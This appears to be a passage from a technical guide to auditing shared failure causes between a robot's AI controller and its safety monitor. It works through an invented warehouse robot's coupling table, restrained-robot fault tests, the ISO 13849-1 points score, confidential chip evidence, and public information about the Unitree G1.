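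An inventory is more useful if it includes a *hash* for each file, a short code that changes when the file's contents change. If a model file in the controller has the same hash as one in the monitor, the two files almost certainly contain the same model. Different hashes are much weaker evidence that the models are independent, because the two may differ only in their final training steps. The auditor should also read the hashes from the deployed robot, because its software may have changed since the maker compiled the inventory.

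Interviews can reveal couplings that appear in no document. On the invented robot, both development teams took the 1-meter limit from the same requirements document, and both measured it from the front of the chassis without asking whether that was the right place. At normal load the robot stops after 72 cm, 28 cm short of the person, but some boxes stick out 30 cm in front, so they would hit the person. The auditor can use a ruler and the source code to check what the engineers say.

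### The coupling table

The table shows the auditor's record for the invented robot after the tests described below.

| Shared element | Fault | Effect on both systems | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery and bus | Voltage dips when the motors stall | Both may restart; the stop wires go dead | Schematic, supply test | Contained |
| AI chip | Overheating or a defect | Controller fails; island falls silent or wrongly sends permission | Restart test; the chip's failure analysis | Silence contained; wrong permission unknown |
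| AI module's oscillator | Stops or runs slow | Controller and island stop or slow down | Circuit board, clock test | Stop contained; slowing undetected |
| GPU | Controller uses nearly all its capacity | Person detector reports too late | Load test | Exposed |
| Camera | Image freezes | Both continue to see an empty aisle | Wiring, sensor test | Exposed |
| Image-processing network | Misses a kneeling person | Controller drives on; island sends permission | Software inventory | Exposed |
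| Robot's network | Cable breaks or traffic floods it | Speed commands and permission messages stop | Network test | Contained |
| Cable duct | Battery tray crushes the cables | Commands stop; the stop wires stay live | Inspection of an opened robot | Exposed |
| Update package | Faulty release | Both change on the same night | Contract, update test | Exposed |
| Requirements document | Distance measured from the chassis | Both ignore a protruding box | Interviews, source code | Exposed |

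In a top-down search, the auditor quickly reaches the camera and the image-processing network just by asking why the robot might fail to stop for a person.

The auditor finds the cable problem by opening the robot. The schematic shows two separate stop wires, but both run behind the battery tray in the same duct as the network cable and a 24-volt supply wire. A technician who forces the battery into place could break the network cable and press the supply wire against both stop wires. The drives would then stop receiving speed commands from the controller and hold the last speed they received. The microcontroller would switch off its outputs, but the damaged supply wire would keep the stop wires at 24 volts. The robot would continue at 1.5 meters per second, and neither system could stop it.

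The FAA describes a similar failure that analysts can easily overlook, in which an intermittent short circuit in a monitored signal's path defeats the monitor. On this robot, the maker could route the stop wires separately and set the drives to stop after 50 milliseconds without a command. The microcontroller could also switch off each stop wire in turn for less than a millisecond, too briefly for the drives to react. If a wire's voltage doesn't drop during this test, the wire has a short circuit.

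A larger change, wiring a laser scanner directly to the microcontroller, would deal with three of the exposed rows. The robot could then stop for anything solid within 1 meter of its front, whatever the island reports, without depending on the camera, the image-processing network or the GPU. It would also stop for stray boxes, and the scanner could miss glass, so the maker would have to measure the scanner's coverage. The requirements problem would remain if the same engineers set the scanner's distance limit by measuring from the front of the chassis.

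The Certification Management Team likewise prefers protection at a high level of the design, because this protects against more kinds of mistakes than a low-level measure such as a second compiler.

Makers may also defend leaving a coupling in place by citing a long accident-free record or a simple design. The aviation authorities accept either argument only in limited cases. For service history, they expect an analysis of how similar the earlier uses were and what has changed since, so a robot's record under last year's controller is weak evidence about a retrained one. They call simplicity "a characteristic to be demonstrated, not just an argument to be claimed". If the maker says the microcontroller's program is too simple to contain mistakes, the auditor can ask for tests that cover all its foreseeable operating conditions.

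### Testing a restrained robot

Before the tests, technicians raise the robot's wheels off the floor and fence off the area. They also add a hand-operated switch that disconnects the battery without using the robot's own stop path. A walking robot needs an overhead harness instead of raised wheels, and the auditor has to check that the robot stayed upright without the harness holding it up.

A separate recorder, with its own battery and clock, measures the voltage on the stop wires and the speed of the wheels. It is needed because the fault under test may corrupt or delay the robot's internal logs. Tests that could damage the electronics, such as a voltage surge, should be run on a spare circuit board.

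| Test | Expected result | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt the supply, then lower it gradually | The stop wires go dead before the microcontroller's supply leaves its permitted range, and stay dead until a deliberate restart | The motors can run while the monitor is down or restarting |
| Stop the AI module's oscillator, then run it at half speed | The stop wires go dead within 30 ms of the last message on time | The monitor shares the clock, or its time limit is too generous |
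| Load the AI computer fully | The brakes engage within 0.37 s after a dummy appears, or the robot stops by itself | The controller can starve the monitor of computing time |
| Cut the network, then flood it | The stop wires go dead within 30 ms, and the robot does not move when the network recovers | The monitor cannot stop the robot without the network |
| Freeze the camera image while its timestamps advance | The robot stops | The monitor checks the time of an image but not its content |
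| Restart the controller | The microcontroller keeps running, and the motors stay off until a deliberate command | The two share a reset line, or a restart counts as permission to move |
| Install an update | The motors stay off, and only the files named in the release notes change | The two share an updater, a library or a model |

The supply test needs power interruptions of many lengths, such as from 1 millisecond to 1 second. A very short interruption may have no effect, and a long one shuts everything down. Problems are more likely in between, when one processor restarts while another keeps running on stored charge. On the invented robot, a 40-millisecond interruption restarts the AI module but not the microcontroller. The robot passes because the microcontroller stops receiving permission and switches off the stop wires.

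The clock test is less reassuring. When the oscillator stops, the messages stop too, and the brakes engage. But when it runs at half speed, the messages arrive every 20 milliseconds, which is still within the microcontroller's 30-millisecond limit, so there is no warning. The reaction time rises from 0.18 seconds to as much as 0.32, which is just short enough to protect a person but uses up most of the margin. A limit of 15 milliseconds would detect the slowdown.

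A heavy load on the computer dangerously delays braking. The auditor makes the controller process its most demanding recorded scenes and then moves a dummy into the camera's view. The brakes now take 0.42 seconds to engage. At 1.5 meters per second, the robot would travel 0.63 meters in that time and another 0.45 meters while braking, a total of 1.08 meters, so it would hit a person 1 meter away. The safety island could prevent this by withdrawing permission to move whenever the latest detection is too old.

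In the sensor test, the auditor records an image of an empty aisle and feeds it to the AI module repeatedly with fresh timestamps. The robot's wheels keep turning when a dummy appears. Comparing successive images would help, because electrical noise makes each image from a working camera slightly different. If two are identical, the image is probably frozen. This check would not detect a dirty lens or a person the network fails to recognize.

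The robot passes the network and restart tests, but the update test reveals another coupling. The release notes describe an improvement to the controller's steering, but the hashes show that the image-processing network has changed too. The person detector uses this network, so the controller update has also changed the monitor. The maker now has to measure the monitor's coverage again, as it would after any retraining, and the auditor has to repeat the load test.

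Passing a test once is weak evidence that a robot can handle a fault that depends on timing. If the robot stops correctly in 30 out of 30 trials, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about one time in ten. Lowering that limit to one in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure. An automatic test rig can run them overnight, varying when each fault begins.

### The points score in ISO 13849-1

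Many robot makers already have a number for common causes. Annex F of ISO 13849-1 awards points for protective measures, which Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* set out:

| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Physical separation between signal paths | 15 |
| Diversity of technology, design or physical principle | 20 |
| Protection against excess voltage, current or pressure | 15 |
| Well-tried components | 5 |
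| Use of a failure analysis in the design | 5 |
| Training in common-cause failures | 5 |
| Immunity to electromagnetic interference | 25 |
| Immunity to temperature, shock, vibration and humidity | 10 |

A design needs 65 of the 100 points to pass. Engineers award all the points for a measure or none, so a partly completed measure scores zero.

Suppose the maker of the invented robot scores its two stop circuits. They are identical and run through one duct, so they score zero for both separation and diversity. If the maker has taken all the other measures, the total is 15 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 25 + 10 = 65, which is enough to pass. The zero for separation reflects the weakness the auditor found behind the battery tray, but the other measures make up the lost points.

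The identical circuits are not unusual. According to Staebler and colleagues, ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 allow the same component in both channels of a redundant design, while ISO 26262 typically does not. The score is only one of several requirements, so an assessor could still reject the shared duct under the single-fault rule, which applies to the two-channel designs that ISO 13849 calls categories 3 and 4.

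The score also covers only the channels that someone chose to compare. A score for the stop circuits does not cover the camera, the GPU or the image-processing network earlier in the chain. If the maker scored the controller against the monitor instead, the table would still leave out training images, updates and misunderstood requirements.

DGUV explains that the 2023 edition handles systematic failures in a separate section, which now requires a plan for preventing them. The edition has no specific requirements for AI software. The points score therefore doesn't cover a person detector that misses kneeling people, and the rest of the standard has little guidance on it.

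Safety engineers disagree about whether to use numbers for this kind of judgment. Young and Walker want a score for dependent failure analyses, with a pass mark for each safety level, but argue that it should not feed into failure rates because many of the decisions concern systematic faults. IEC 61508, in contrast, uses its own points to choose a beta factor. The Certification Management Team wants engineers to describe which errors a measure covers and which it doesn't, without quantifying the coverage.

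Verbal ratings are more useful than points for an outside audit. Six contained couplings cannot compensate for one exposed camera, so a points total would hide the most important result. Points can still help a maker catch a missing routine measure, such as a test for electromagnetic interference.

### Documents under a nondisclosure agreement

The table does not show whether the island could wrongly keep sending permission if the AI chip overheats. That depends on the chip's internal layout and self-tests, which a test of the whole robot can hardly cover.

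The chip designer may have examined this. Chonnad and colleagues, who work for the chip-design company Synopsys, say that customers receive a dependent failure analysis report as standard with the company's circuit designs for cars. So the robot maker may be able to get such a report from its supplier, though perhaps only under a nondisclosure agreement.

Public documents can omit the results of a safety analysis, as NVIDIA's do for its robot computer. The product brief lists a safety manual, an inspection report from TÜV Rheinland and a failure analysis known as an FMEDA, which sets out how parts can fail and which failures the self-tests detect. The brief gives the chip's safety ratings but no failure rates, and it doesn't list the causes of failure that the island and the GPU share.

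An auditor who signs the agreement can read the evidence but may not be allowed to publish it. Someone injured by the robot, or a company deciding whether to buy it, then has to trust the auditor's verdict.

Two measures can reduce the problem. The auditor can ask the supplier for a signed, public answer to a narrow question, such as "Does any one voltage regulator supply both the GPU and the safety island?" A yes or no reveals little about the design. The auditor can also publish an entry for every confidential document, giving its title, version and date, the question it was meant to answer, and whether it did. For the invented robot, the entry might read:

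The auditor asks whether a defect shared with the GPU can make the island send permission when it shouldn't. Version 2.1 of the chip's failure analysis covers single defects but not overheating, so the auditor records the answer as unknown.

This shows the robot maker what to ask for next and keeps later readers from assuming the missing information means nobody found a problem.

If the supplier refuses access altogether, the robot maker can wire a laser scanner to the microcontroller so that the robot stops even if the island keeps sending permission. Nobody would then need to know the chip's layout to show that one defect in the chip cannot defeat both the controller and the whole monitor.

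### What public sources reveal about the Unitree G1

The Unitree G1, the humanoid that Ding and colleagues connected to a light curtain, allows a partial comparison with a robot on sale. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes how researchers took one apart and studied its components, internal services and outside connections. They found previously undocumented, persistent connections that send data out of the robot. They were studying security, but the finding also matters for safety audits because the maker's network diagram may be incomplete.

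zeulewan's *Hardware*, a user's technical notes, lists one 46.8-volt battery and no option for wall power. One computer runs the walking controller, the network manager and a bridge for remote communication. If the network manager used too much of that computer's processing time or memory, it could disturb the robot's balance.

Owners cannot easily check how well Unitree has separated these programs. In its guide to the G1, Weston Robot describes the control computer as "Not accessible to public". Buyers of the educational version get a second computer on the same internal network for their own programs.

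Buyers can also add shared parts. Students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that connects the G1 to common robotics software. It both sends walking and arm commands and contains the emergency mode, so a crash could disable both. An audit therefore has to cover the buyer's additions as well as the original robot.

| Shared element of the G1 | Public evidence | Provisional rating |
|---|---|---|
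| Battery | A single battery powers the robot | Exposed for sudden loss of power, because the robot can fall |
| Control computer | Runs walking, networking and remote communication | Exposed for any stop request that depends on it |
| Internal network | Connects the control and development computers | Unknown, because the effect of a flood depends on the joint drives |
| Regulators and oscillators | Not settled by these sources | Unknown |
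| Joint drives | Not settled by these sources | Unknown |

The last row matters most because a crashed computer is less dangerous than the table suggests if the drives respond safely by themselves when commands stop. An auditor could test this without Unitree's documents by putting the robot in a harness, stopping the control computer while the robot stands, and recording what each joint does.
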